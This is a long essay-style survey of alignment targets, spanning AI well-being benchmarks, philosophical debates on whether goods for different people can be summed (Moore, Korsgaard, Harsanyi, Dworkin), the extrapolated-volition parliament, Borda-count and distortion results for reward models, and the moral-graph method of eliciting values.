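In one example, someone hurt by a close friend asks how to forgive. Advice that forgiveness helps a person heal scores well on the general criteria but badly on the Christian ones, which favour an answer grounded in scripture and prayer. The models also rank differently. Two versions of Grok lead on the general criteria with 85 but score 63 on the Christian ones, where a Qwen model leads with 70.

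The fall in the scores is not surprising, since the Christian criteria give credit for religious reasoning, which models can supply when asked but rarely offer otherwise. The more useful finding is that people who agree on all seven headings can still disagree about what falls under them. The general scores of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini are also each 12 points higher on the revised questions than they were in 2025, probably more because the test changed than because the models did.

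*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent effort, draws on 26 benchmarks rather than a single authoritative list. It turns them into 809 measures, 460 of helpful behaviour and 349 of harmful behaviour. Simulated teenagers and adults held 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten leading models. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The simulated users were trying to draw out failures, so these are not the rates that ordinary users would see.

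Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that no definitive taxonomy of human outcomes is attainable, and they invite experts and affected communities to propose more measures. This invitation makes omissions easier to repair, which matters a great deal if Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are right, but it doesn't settle how much weight each measure should get. Most existing benchmarks concentrate on mental and emotional well-being, so if every measure counted equally, that subject would dominate because researchers had written the most tests for it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did test their comparisons of models under other weightings.

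In one of their examples, about paternalism, a learner cannot decide between a design course and a programming course and presses the model to choose. The model passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the courses by their own interests and priorities. A test like this makes respect for people's judgement one of hundreds of items on the list.

None of the three benchmarks measures whether anyone's life went better. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that this would require following people over time.

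### Well-being as the target

Before any of these benchmarks existed, Gabriel considered whether AI should aim at people's objective interests, and he saw a good deal in favour of it. Nobody can observe well-being directly, but researchers can collect evidence about what makes lives go well. Philosophers disagree about its nature, but most people accept some core elements, such as health, security, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and Nussbaum's capabilities have found some acceptance across cultures. A system that aimed at people's objective interests would not help them harm themselves, whereas one that followed their preferences might. If it served a group, it would also be less likely to harm some members to satisfy others' wishes.

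Re-scoring the flourishing benchmark by Christian criteria suggests that agreement on core elements may not go very deep. But the health score fell only 5 points under the new criteria, so Gabriel's claim holds up best for the elements closest to bodily need.

Gabriel nevertheless finds human interests an incomplete target. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and blaming an innocent person may be in a society's interest if it prevents violence, but neither is permissible. The target also leaves out things that matter without being good for anyone, such as the intrinsic value of the environment. The objection about the environment applies to lists of personal goods but not to Frankena's kind of list, which could include nature. The scapegoat case is a problem for both kinds of list, because it concerns what a system may do to produce goods, whichever goods they are. Gabriel therefore treats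 human interests as a rough boundary that AI should not cross, and looks to moral principles for the rest.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively support flourishing, not only to respect a boundary. They do not choose among theories of the good life, because they expect the theories' elements to work together. Virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, achieving them brings satisfaction, and satisfaction brings happiness. This is often true, and then a system doesn't need to know which theory is right. For instance, the three theories in the example agree while Ana loves music.

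Combining theories is harder when they conflict. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a "conflict gap" in current training methods, where a language model judges answers by a set of principles and settles any moral conflict between them without anyone examining how. They call for reward models that can represent tensions, such as that between honesty and comfort, and for systems that sometimes resist a user's short-term preferences in favour of the user's stated long-term goals. They also discuss institutions for resolving disputes, but they mainly leave the decision to individuals and communities, so that one person can ask for an assistant that simply follows instructions and another for one that holds them to their ideals.

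That answer settles many conflicts in practice, but it isn't neutral between the theories. If Ana has lost interest in music, she should still play according to the list, but watch films according to the desire theory. Letting her decide makes her attitudes decisive, as they would be on a theory of global desires. A list theorist could accept this as a rule about authority while still thinking that she often chooses what is worse for her. The rule is also unreliable when her attitudes are. Once the assistant has hooked her on the phone game, she may gladly authorise more of it. To object, the assistant would need either a list on which the game scores badly or a record of what she wanted before.

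## Whether goods for different people can be added up

An assistant could know exactly what is good for Ana and still not know what to do when her good conflicts with someone else's. Suppose she wants to practise at ten in the evening, and her neighbour Ben wants to sleep. An assistant that aims at the combined good of persons has to weigh her gain against his loss, and the obvious way is to give each a number and add them. Philosophers disagree about whether the sum means anything, partly because they disagree about what "good for" means.

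### Moore's challenge to "good for me"

In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that the things I get can belong to me but their goodness cannot. Calling something my own good can therefore only mean that it, or my having it, is good absolutely. So if it is good for Ana to have an hour's practice, everyone else has as much reason as she does to aim at her having it. Moore uses this argument against egoists, who hold that each person's own happiness is the only good. On his reading, they claim that many different things are each the only good thing.

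If Moore is right, goods for different people are easy to add up. The good of Ana's practice and the good of Ben's sleep count toward the same total, and it makes no difference to that total which person has which good.

Regan (2004), in *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, accepts that people should care about what happens in others' lives, but doubts that the reason is a duty to promote others' well-being. According to Rosati (2007), he holds that the good consists of pleasurable experiences of worthy objects and activities. When Ana enjoys playing well, something good happens, and it happens in her life. Regan describes goodness as the most fundamental "to-be-promotedness" property (quoted in Scanlon 2023). On his view, then, anyone who can promote Ana's enjoyment has a reason to do so, and calling it good *for* her adds nothing to that reason.

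Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, compares two arguments for promoting pleasure. The first has three premises: we should promote what is good, only what is good for individuals is good, and only pleasure is good for individuals. The second replaces the last two with the premise that only pleasure is good. Both conclude that we should promote pleasure, so Hurka asks what "good for" adds. Absolute goodness can depend on relations, as when knowledge is good because a belief matches the world. So to differ from "good", "good for Ana" must mean more than that a thing is good because of some relation to her, such as appealing to her. It might mean that the goodness itself is somehow relative to her, but Hurka finds that nobody has explained what this would be.

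Rosati replies that being good for someone is a distinct kind of value that comes from the value of persons. On this view, Ana's enjoyment matters because Ana matters, and this gives everybody a reason to care about it. Rosati therefore agrees with Moore about who has reasons to promote Ana's good but disagrees about where those reasons come from. Regan reports that when he looks for some deep worth in himself that would make his life important, he finds none. Hurka answers that a follower of Moore could say that persons are good absolutely, and that their pleasures are good because the persons are.

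Kraut (2011), in *Against Absolute Goodness*, rejects Moore's notion of absolute goodness altogether. He compares it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. If Ana's pleasure were both good for her and good absolutely, he argues, we would have two reasons to promote it and would count it twice. He also describes a mathematician who teaches her son mathematics only to increase the world's mathematical knowledge, whether or not the boy benefits, and calls her motive "chilly".

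Hurka answers both points well. Someone who believes only in absolute goodness counts the pleasure once, and can criticise the mathematician for neglecting her son's enjoyment, which is a greater good than the progress of mathematics. Hurka also has an argument about adding goods. If one act is better for Ana and another is better for Ben, we can't choose between them until we know which is *better*, and this can't mean better for Ana or better for Ben. So anyone who wants to compare people's goods seems to need the neutral notion that Kraut rejects.

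### Korsgaard's argument against sums

Korsgaard reverses Moore's order of explanation in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, chapters from a book in progress that she presented in 2025. She argues that everything good is good for some person or animal, and that this is what makes it good. Carrots are good for rabbits because they meet a rabbit's nutritional needs. If a carrot were simply a good thing that the rabbit happened to have, it would be good for a cat to have one too. Similarly, friendship is good for people but not for solitary tortoises. If Moore says it is good that Ana has friends, we can ask why, and the natural answer is that friends are good for her.

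The carrot is a weak example because it is only a means. Hurka can say that it produces something good in rabbits but not in cats. Friendship is a better example, but Hurka can agree that its goodness depends on what kind of creature has it while denying that this makes the goodness itself relative.

Korsgaard still allows that an end can be called good, and not only good for someone. People call an end good in this sense when they conclude that it is worth pursuing, provided they can pursue it by acting rightly. Some things that are good for someone don't qualify, such as the steely heart and steady aim that are good for an aspiring assassin but that nobody has to help him acquire. This lets her answer Hurka, because the neutral judgement he asks for is a judgement about what to do. That judgement depends on what is right as well as on what is good for each person, so it cannot be a total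 of goods that we work out first.

Korsgaard objects to adding up what is good for different people because she thinks goodness is a relation, not a property. A bouquet of red flowers is red because each flower is, but what is good for Adam added to what is good for Bella need not be good for anyone. Suppose each has 6 units of happiness, and moving some chocolate from Adam to Bella would leave him with 5 and her with 9. The total would rise from 12 to 14, but there is no "Adam+Bella" who would be better off. The move is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and she thinks "that is all there is to say".

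Korsgaard gave another example in an interview that Erich posted on the forum LessWrong. Suppose Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than she does. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should then take it from her and give it to him. Korsgaard denies that this would make things better on the whole. Goods can seem to add up because everyone thinks it better to do something good for both Jack and Jill than something good for Jack alone.

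So on her view, the clearly better changes are those that benefit someone and harm nobody. Korsgaard (2013), in *The Relational Nature of the Good*, likewise holds that something is absolutely good only if it is good for everyone concerned. A society can still pursue a common good, just as a couple can do what is good for their marriage and so for each of them. Her main example is John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own religion or aims in life, so that the principles are good for each citizen separately.

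### Many gain and one loses

The claim that goodness is a relation does not by itself show that goods for different people cannot be added. Debts are relations too. If a town owes Ana 50 euros and Ben 30, it owes 80 euros altogether, although nobody is owed 80. The town treasurer can still use that total. Korsgaard therefore needs a further reason to think that a total of goods should not guide anyone. Her reason is that using it shows disrespect for each individual.

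The convertible example does not test that reason on its own, because the car belongs to Jill, and taking it looks like theft whatever we think about adding up goods for different people. If the car belonged to nobody and the assistant had to give it to Jack or Jill, giving it to Jack because he would enjoy it more would seem reasonable.

Korsgaard can accept this, because she objects to adding people's goods, not to comparing them. She thinks we should save one person's life rather than give chocolates to thousands, since the person in danger has a greater claim on our help than any of the others. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, she denies that there is a point of view from which people matter more than other animals, but she allows comparisons of benefits when the same kinds of things are good for everyone involved.

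Suppose that moving a bus stop would save each of 1,000 residents ten minutes a day but make Ana lose one minute. If we can say only that the move is better for them and worse for her, we have no reason to make it, which is hard to believe. Extending Korsgaard's comparison of claims to cover losses gives us a reason, because each of the residents would gain more than Ana would lose. In other cases, this method and adding lead to different conclusions.

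| Choice | Adding up | Comparing people one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 residents save ten minutes each, Ana loses one | Move the stop | Move the stop |
| 1,000 residents save one minute each, Ana loses ten | Move the stop | Leave it |
| Save five lives or one other life | Save the five | The numbers give no reason either way |

Comparing people one at a time, as in the middle row, is attractive because it stops small conveniences from outweighing one person's serious loss. But ten minutes is not a serious loss, and this method would leave the stop where it is even if moving it would save a million residents a minute each.

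Korsgaard accepts the result about lives. She follows John Taurek, who suggested tossing a coin so that all six people have an equal chance of being saved. Taurek thinks that if we told David, the one person, that five deaths are worse than one, David could ask "Worse for whom?" Korsgaard adds an argument from Kant. Things with a price have equivalents that can replace them, but persons do not, and choosing the five because there are more of them treats any one of their lives as equivalent to David's.

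We can defend saving the larger group without adding up lives. Suppose six people agree on a rule before they know which of them will be in the group of five. Tossing a coin gives each a 1/2 chance of surviving, while saving the larger group gives each a 5/6 chance. Saving the larger group is then better for each of them separately, which makes it a common good in Korsgaard's sense. She also accepts that we can owe duties to people identified only by their role, such as whoever will live in a world we create, so she has no obvious reason to reject a rule that is good for whoever turns out to need rescue.

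The same argument supports moving the bus stop, if residents can expect to gain from most decisions of that kind. It fails for people who can expect to lose, such as a resident at the edge of town who is inconvenienced by every new timetable. He can't take comfort in a rule that would have been good for him if he had lived somewhere else. An assistant that worked by totals would need to keep a record of who had lost in earlier decisions, because the totals would not show it.

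### Caring about a person

Korsgaard told Erich that for utilitarians people are "just the place where the valuable things happen". Elizabeth Anderson, Stephen Darwall and David Velleman developed different versions of the view that what is good for a person matters because the person matters. This view avoids treating people as mere locations of value, but it doesn't rule out comparing or adding up goods for different people.

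Anderson argued in 1993 that, at the most basic level, we value people, animals and things, and that most states of affairs are worth wanting only because we care about someone or something in them. Darwall's *rational-care* view (2002) defines what is good for Ana as what someone who cared about her should want for her sake. Velleman concluded that a person's good has only conditional value, since others have reason to care about Ana's good only if she herself is worth caring about.

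This resembles Frick's account of conditional reasons. If happiness matters only for the sake of the people who have it, that by itself gives us no reason to create more people so that there is more happiness.

Hurka reports the objection that Darwall's definition seems circular. Caring about Ana may simply be wanting what is good for her, in which case the definition uses the idea it was meant to explain. Darwall's defence is that care is an attitude we can recognise in a parent or a friend without first having a theory of well-being. Even if that is right, caring about someone can make us want things for them that do not benefit them. A loving father, for example, may want his daughter to keep a promise even if keeping it will ruin her.

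The rational-care view also leaves open what to do when people's goods conflict. Someone who cares about both Ana and Ben has a reason to want each of them to do well, and may decide that it is better if more of them do well. But they cannot think that Ben's good night's sleep makes up *to Ana* for the practice she missed. Hurka points out that people who add goods can agree. Ana's lost pleasure is a separate good that could have existed, unlike the 20 dollars someone gives up to get 50, which the larger sum includes. So one can regret losing her pleasure while thinking that the total is higher. The difference between adding goods and caring about persons is therefore clearer in choices about whom to create than in choices about how to treat existing people.

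### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for sums that does not begin by assuming that anyone's goods can be added. He considered choices between gambles, or *lotteries*, which give various outcomes with known probabilities, and made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries are consistent in the sense of expected utility theory, so that a *utility function* can represent them. The person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
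- The social ranking, by which someone acting for the whole group would choose, is consistent in the same sense.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking puts them level. This is a version of the *Pareto principle*.

Harsanyi proved that the social utility of a lottery $p$ must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W(p) = a_1 u_1(p) + a_2 u_2(p) + \dots + a_n u_n(p) + b$$

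where $u_i(p)$ is the expected utility of $p$ for person $i$, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ and $b$ are constants.

The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that two lotteries that give everyone the same utilities must have the same social utility. So $W$ depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, and the social utility is the average of the two social utilities. $W$ therefore always turns averages into averages, and a function that does this has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. If we also assume that a lottery is socially better whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, all the weights can be positive.

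This is a serious reply to Korsgaard, because $W$ does not have to be good for anyone. It describes how an agent who meets the three conditions must choose for a group. Anyone who objects to adding up goods for different people therefore has to reject one of those conditions.

The condition on the social ranking is the most doubtful. Under this condition, if giving the town's only practice room to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, then tossing a coin between them is equally good, because the value of the toss is the average of two equal values. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss seems better because it gives both a chance. One can answer that losing after a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance, and give it a different utility. But the utilities then have to reflect how people were treated as well as what they received.

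### Whose scale?

The theorem does not determine the weights, so it does not show that a unit of Ana's utility is worth as much as a unit of Ben's.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben on a doubled scale | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

On the original scales, P has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. If we double Ben's scale, Q has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.3. Doubling every number changes none of Ben's choices, even between gambles, so his preferences are the same on both scales. As with Ana's lessons, we cannot use the choice model to separate the size of a person's scores from how reliably the person chooses, so no amount of data about Ben's choices can show which scale is right.

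The result changes when Ben's scale is 1.25 times the original, so if the other evidence about Ana and Ben puts the right factor between 1.5 and 3, the assistant can choose Q without knowing the exact figure. People often make rough comparisons like this, and hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for Ben than a missed evening of practice is for Ana.

Harsanyi thought that we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. This raises Rosati's and Sobel's problem about idealization again, since someone who could fully appreciate Ana's life might be unable to appreciate Ben's. Two people might also imagine both lives equally well but disagree about which they would rather have.

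A formula would avoid the need for such judgements. One could rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but then a person choosing a paint colour would have as much influence as one choosing whether to have an operation. Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post about AI systems that serve whole populations, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Bob gives the highest score to exactly one of $N$ options and the lowest to all the others. His scores hardly vary, so the method stretches them until his favourite is about $\sqrt{N}$ points above everything else.

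Suppose the other 10,000 people in Bob's town each find half the options about as good as possible and half about as bad as possible. After rescaling, the best and worst options differ by at most 2 points for each of them, so together they can lose at most 20,000 points. A town plan with 29 separate yes-or-no decisions has about 537 million versions, so Bob's favourite is about 23,000 points better for him than the others. He gets his way even if everyone else thinks his plan is the worst possible. Bob's fussiness is a poor reason for the formula to give him this power.

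### Does the sum measure well-being?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and that he needs a separate argument to show that these utilities measure how well off people are. This objection would remain even if we knew the right weights.

Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100, and Ana and Ben are each cautious enough to be indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. The square root of well-being is a utility function that fits this choice, since $\sqrt{25} = 5$ is the average of 10 and 0. One option gives Ana 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first option has more total well-being, 100 compared with 72, but the second has the larger sum of utilities, $6 + 6 = 12$ compared with $10 + 0 = 10$.

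A social ranking that adds these utilities meets all of Harsanyi's conditions, but it favours people who are worse off instead of maximising total well-being. So the theorem supports utilitarianism only if the numbers that describe people's attitudes to risk also measure their good. John Broome has defended a link of this kind, but it is an additional claim about well-being. If it is false, a value learner that inferred utilities from people's gambles and added them would let people's caution about risk affect its moral ranking, though nobody had decided that it should.

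### Preferences about other people's lives

Another difficulty is that people have preferences about each other. Ronald Dworkin called a preference *personal* if it is for one's own enjoyment of some good, and *external* if it is about which goods other people should get. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents would use the pool, 50 would use the theatre, and 20 would use neither but support the pool because they admire athletes. If every preference counts equally, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin regards this as double counting, because the swimmers get 20 votes from their admirers on top of their own 40.

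Contempt has the opposite effect. If enough people want a group to have less, counting that preference gives the group less because others despise it. Dworkin thought this defeats utilitarianism's main attraction, which is that it seems to treat everyone as an equal. He also thought that personal and external preferences are often too entangled to separate in practice, and he defended individual rights partly as protection against decisions that external preferences are likely to sway.

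Harsanyi made a narrower exclusion, ignoring only antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. Suppose 10,000 people would each gain 0.001 from seeing Ana humiliated, and she would lose 5. Their total gain is 10, so humiliating her would increase the plain sum. Harsanyi would leave out their pleasure because he thought utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else.

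This fits the rational-care view well, but it changes what the theorem is about. The individual utilities now represent the preferences that would remain after someone had removed the malicious part, rather than people's actual preferences, and the Pareto principle has to apply to those edited preferences. The mathematics is the same, but a learner cannot infer the utilities directly from people's choices. It would have to determine whether Ben wants Ana to stop playing so that he can sleep or to spite her.

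### A parliament with hostile members

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is meant for humanity as a whole, so it has to combine the wishes of people who may be hostile to each other even after the AI has extrapolated what they want. One version uses the parliament that Bostrom proposed for weighing moral theories. Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates bargain on the assumption that a random draw will settle any vote. This gives minorities some power, because anyone might win the draw. Under ordinary majority voting, a united 51% who thought it slightly better to hurt the other 49% could do so.

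*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* objects that the random draw gives extra power to people who want to harm others. Suppose there are 100 delegates, each with a 1% chance of winning. Ben wants quiet evenings, which would leave Ana 5 units worse off. Her expected loss from his chance of winning is 0.05 units, so she will give up very little to avoid it. Bill believes that everyone else deserves to suffer, and his plan would leave her 1,000 units worse off. Her expected loss from his chance of winning is 10 units, so she will accept any settlement that satisfies him and leaves her less than 10 units worse off. The other delegates are in the same position, and the worse the harm Bill wants, the more he can demand from them. According to the post, Yudkowsky described this problem himself in 2023.

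One reply is to limit how bad any outcome can count as being. If Ana's loss could never exceed 20, she would lose only 0.2 on average under Bill's plan. That would greatly reduce his advantage, but he would still have four times as much leverage over her as Ben, because he wishes her harm. Another reply is that sensible delegates should refuse to give in to threats. But Bill really would choose the harm and is not bluffing to get a better deal, so ignoring him does not remove the danger.

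A stricter remedy would let the delegates vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off, which Korsgaard regards as clearly better. The post argues that in a group of billions there are no such changes, since everything a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, would be worse for someone. This is not an objection to Korsgaard's account of what "better" means, but it shows that the account cannot serve by itself as a rule for action. An AI would need some other way to choose, one that allows some people to end up worse off.

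### Requiring concern or approval

A different proposal is to filter the preferences before anyone bargains over them. The AI would count a preference about Ana only if it expressed concern for her well-being or if she would approve of counting it. Bill's wish that she suffer meets neither condition. Her brother's hope that she recovers from an illness would count, and so would her quartet's wish that she come back to play, provided she approves of counting it.

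The rule goes further than Harsanyi's exclusion because it also stops people who have no malice but want to run Ana's life by their own ideals. It gives her some control over the goals the AI pursues for her, which matters a great deal if the AI is good at achieving its goals. But both conditions need more explanation before a system could apply them.

*Concern* depends on a theory of well-being. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Ana's soul. If sincerity is enough, the rule admits his preference. If the preference must be for something that is good for her, the AI has to know what is good for her. Subjectivists would exclude the inquisitor's plan if nothing about it could appeal to her, while an objective list that includes religion might allow it.

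*Approval* raises the questions about idealization again. A system that can influence Ana can also produce the approval it needs, so the rule should depend on what she would approve of without that influence.

The rule also excludes some preferences that seem decent. Someone who wants rich people to pay more tax has a preference about the rich that may not come from concern for them, and the rich may not approve of it. Poor people's own wish for more money would still count, but a belief in fairness would not. The rule also fails to remove Dworkin's double counting, because it still counts preferences that come from concern for others. If Ana has fifty devoted friends and Ben has none, fifty extra preferences count in favour of her practice over his sleep. The AI could avoid this by treating her friends' concern only as evidence about what is good for her.

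The filter would leave many conflicts in place. Ben's wish for a quiet night is about his own life, so Ana has no veto over it, even though satisfying it means she cannot play. Bill might also want every house on the street to be silent, without mentioning anyone in particular. To filter out this wish, the AI would need to ask whether he would still want silence if it harmed nobody.

So the rule changes what the AI weighs, but the AI still needs a method of weighing Ana's good against Ben's. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that no AI can do what a group wants and also give each member real influence over the AI's goals for that member, because the group may want something for Ana that she rejects. An AI with the filter therefore no longer aims at the group's wishes as a whole. It comes much closer to aiming at the combined good of persons, because it gives central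 place to each person's hopes for their own life and counts other people's hopes for them only on certain conditions.

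## How systems combine what many people value

Developers of language models already weigh different people's preferences against each other, although their method does not look like a voting rule. They ask many people which of two answers is better, fit one reward model to all the replies, and train the language model to score well on it. When people disagree, the fitting procedure determines how much each view counts.

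### One reward model for many people

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. When developers pool comparisons anonymously, hidden context includes each rater's identity and everything about the rater that shapes their answer. The researchers proved that fitting the logistic choice model to such data ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats another one drawn at random. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the same rule for elections in the eighteenth century.

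Suppose the town has to decide how late people may play music. Rule A sets the limit at eleven, B at ten and C at nine. Sixty per cent of residents rank A over B over C, and forty per cent rank B over C over A. A majority vote picks A. Borda's rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so every 100 residents award these points:

| Rule | From the 60 | From the 40 | Total |
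|---|---|---|---|
| A (eleven o'clock) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B (ten o'clock) | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C (nine o'clock) | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, and a reward model would also rank it first. With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 points above A, and C 1.24 points below A. These scores imply that 58% of residents prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. The error arises because the fit matches how often each rule wins overall, and B wins every comparison with C, while A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C.

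Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Ernst Zermelo found the mathematics behind this long before anyone trained a language model. They explain that Borda's rule favours compromises that nobody strongly objects to over options with a narrower majority behind them. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. In the town it seems to be an advantage, since nobody ranks ten o'clock last. But B's victory also depends on things unrelated to what residents want.

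For example, if C makes up less than a fifth of the options people are asked about, A gets the highest score instead. In language-model training, the options are answers a model has written, so a model that writes many slightly different versions of C can make B win. Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-copies as one of the main weaknesses that reward models inherit from Borda's rule.

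The result also depends on how the comparisons are recorded. Many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's answer before they fit the reward model. This replaces Borda's rule with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the town gets A.

Residents can also change the outcome by misreporting. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop to 80 points and A would win with 120.

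The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a reward model that can give any option any score. Real reward models generalise from few comparisons, so they follow Borda's rule only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, even when people disagree, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's utilities differ from the average only by random amounts that are independent and have the same distribution for every option.

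Where disagreement does matter, they propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data did not show which standard had been used. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new method reduced this to 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, though it was two percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful answers. This scoring gives strong objections more weight than Borda's rule does. That may be wise, but better data would not settle the matter, because it is a decision about whose judgement should prevail.

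### How much average welfare is lost

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose the 60% of residents value rule A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1, C at 0.8 and A at 0. On average, B is worth 0.94 and A 0.60. Now suppose the 60% value B at only 0.2, and the 40% hardly care, valuing B at 0.3, C at 0.2 and A at 0.1. Then A is worth 0.64 on average and B 0.24. Residents rank the rules the same way in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings cannot pick the rule with the higher average value in both.

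Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on users' comparisons of answers learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grant out. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

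Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by *distortion*. This is the highest average utility a system could have given its users, divided by the average utility they actually get, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users choose by the logistic model with reliability $\beta$. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

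$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many users take part. Borda's rule can do worse than this, but never worse than the square of it.

| Reliability $\beta$ | How often a user picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

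The worst case gets worse as users become more reliable, because users' mistakes show how strong their preferences are. People make more mistakes when they value two options almost equally. If they never made mistakes, they would choose the same way whether they cared a little or a lot.

An example with $\beta = 5$ shows why more data would not help. About 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08, but every answer wins half its comparisons, so the special answer can't be identified from them.

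*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses direct comparisons instead of scores, and looks for a way of answering, possibly a random mixture, that no alternative beats on average. Standard training can do much worse than either Nash learning or Borda's rule, because it also keeps the language model close to its starting point. If the original model almost never gives the best answer, training has to choose among the remaining answers, which people may have compared mainly with the best one and hardly ever with each other. Gölz and colleagues show that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

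A method with a better guarantee does not always give a better result. If the town's residents always chose what they preferred, Nash learning would pick A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. That would be a mistake if the 60% liked ten o'clock almost as much as eleven and the 40% hated eleven.

Learning more about each person would help. If the assistant could offer Ana the same choices many times, how often she picked each option would show how strongly she preferred it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) takes this approach to average utility, but notes that even large platforms may struggle to get repeated comparisons from one user. Extra assumptions can also help. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that people judge options by weighing a fixed set of features. The limits on distortion then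 depend on the number of features, so adding copies of an option does not make them worse.

The loss of welfare caused by a system may also fall mainly on particular people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the loss to the effects that participants or groups have on one another. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, respond by letting a system give different answers to members of different groups. The groups can overlap, as parents and people who work from home do. With enough data, their method matches the best possible guarantee for every named group at once.

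They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better under random choice than under Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the ratings, and their theorem gives no guarantee for the perfectly consistent choices in the main test. Serving different coffees to different people is also easier than settling a shared question such as the town's rule about evening music, which has to be the same for everyone.

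All these results use average utility as the standard. They assume the kind of sum that Harsanyi's theorem was meant to justify, with everyone's utilities already on a common scale and everyone equally reliable. They also measure welfare by the utilities behind people's choices, which may differ from what is good for them.

### The moral graph

Pairwise comparisons do not record why someone prefers an answer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), therefore ask people for their reasons. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy reflects a value, because the person cares about it beyond its use in making this choice.

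Their method builds a *moral graph* in four steps:

1. A chatbot asks each participant what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult question. If the participant replies with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made or people they admire, and what those people paid attention to.
2. The chatbot checks which of these considerations matter for their own sake and puts them on a *values card*, which participants can edit.
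3. A language model finds cards that might be more and less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress.
4. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority agrees, a link joins the two values for that context.

A value is *wiser* than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against another concern. The researchers find the leading values in each context using PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. If participants judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then the support for B also raises C's score.

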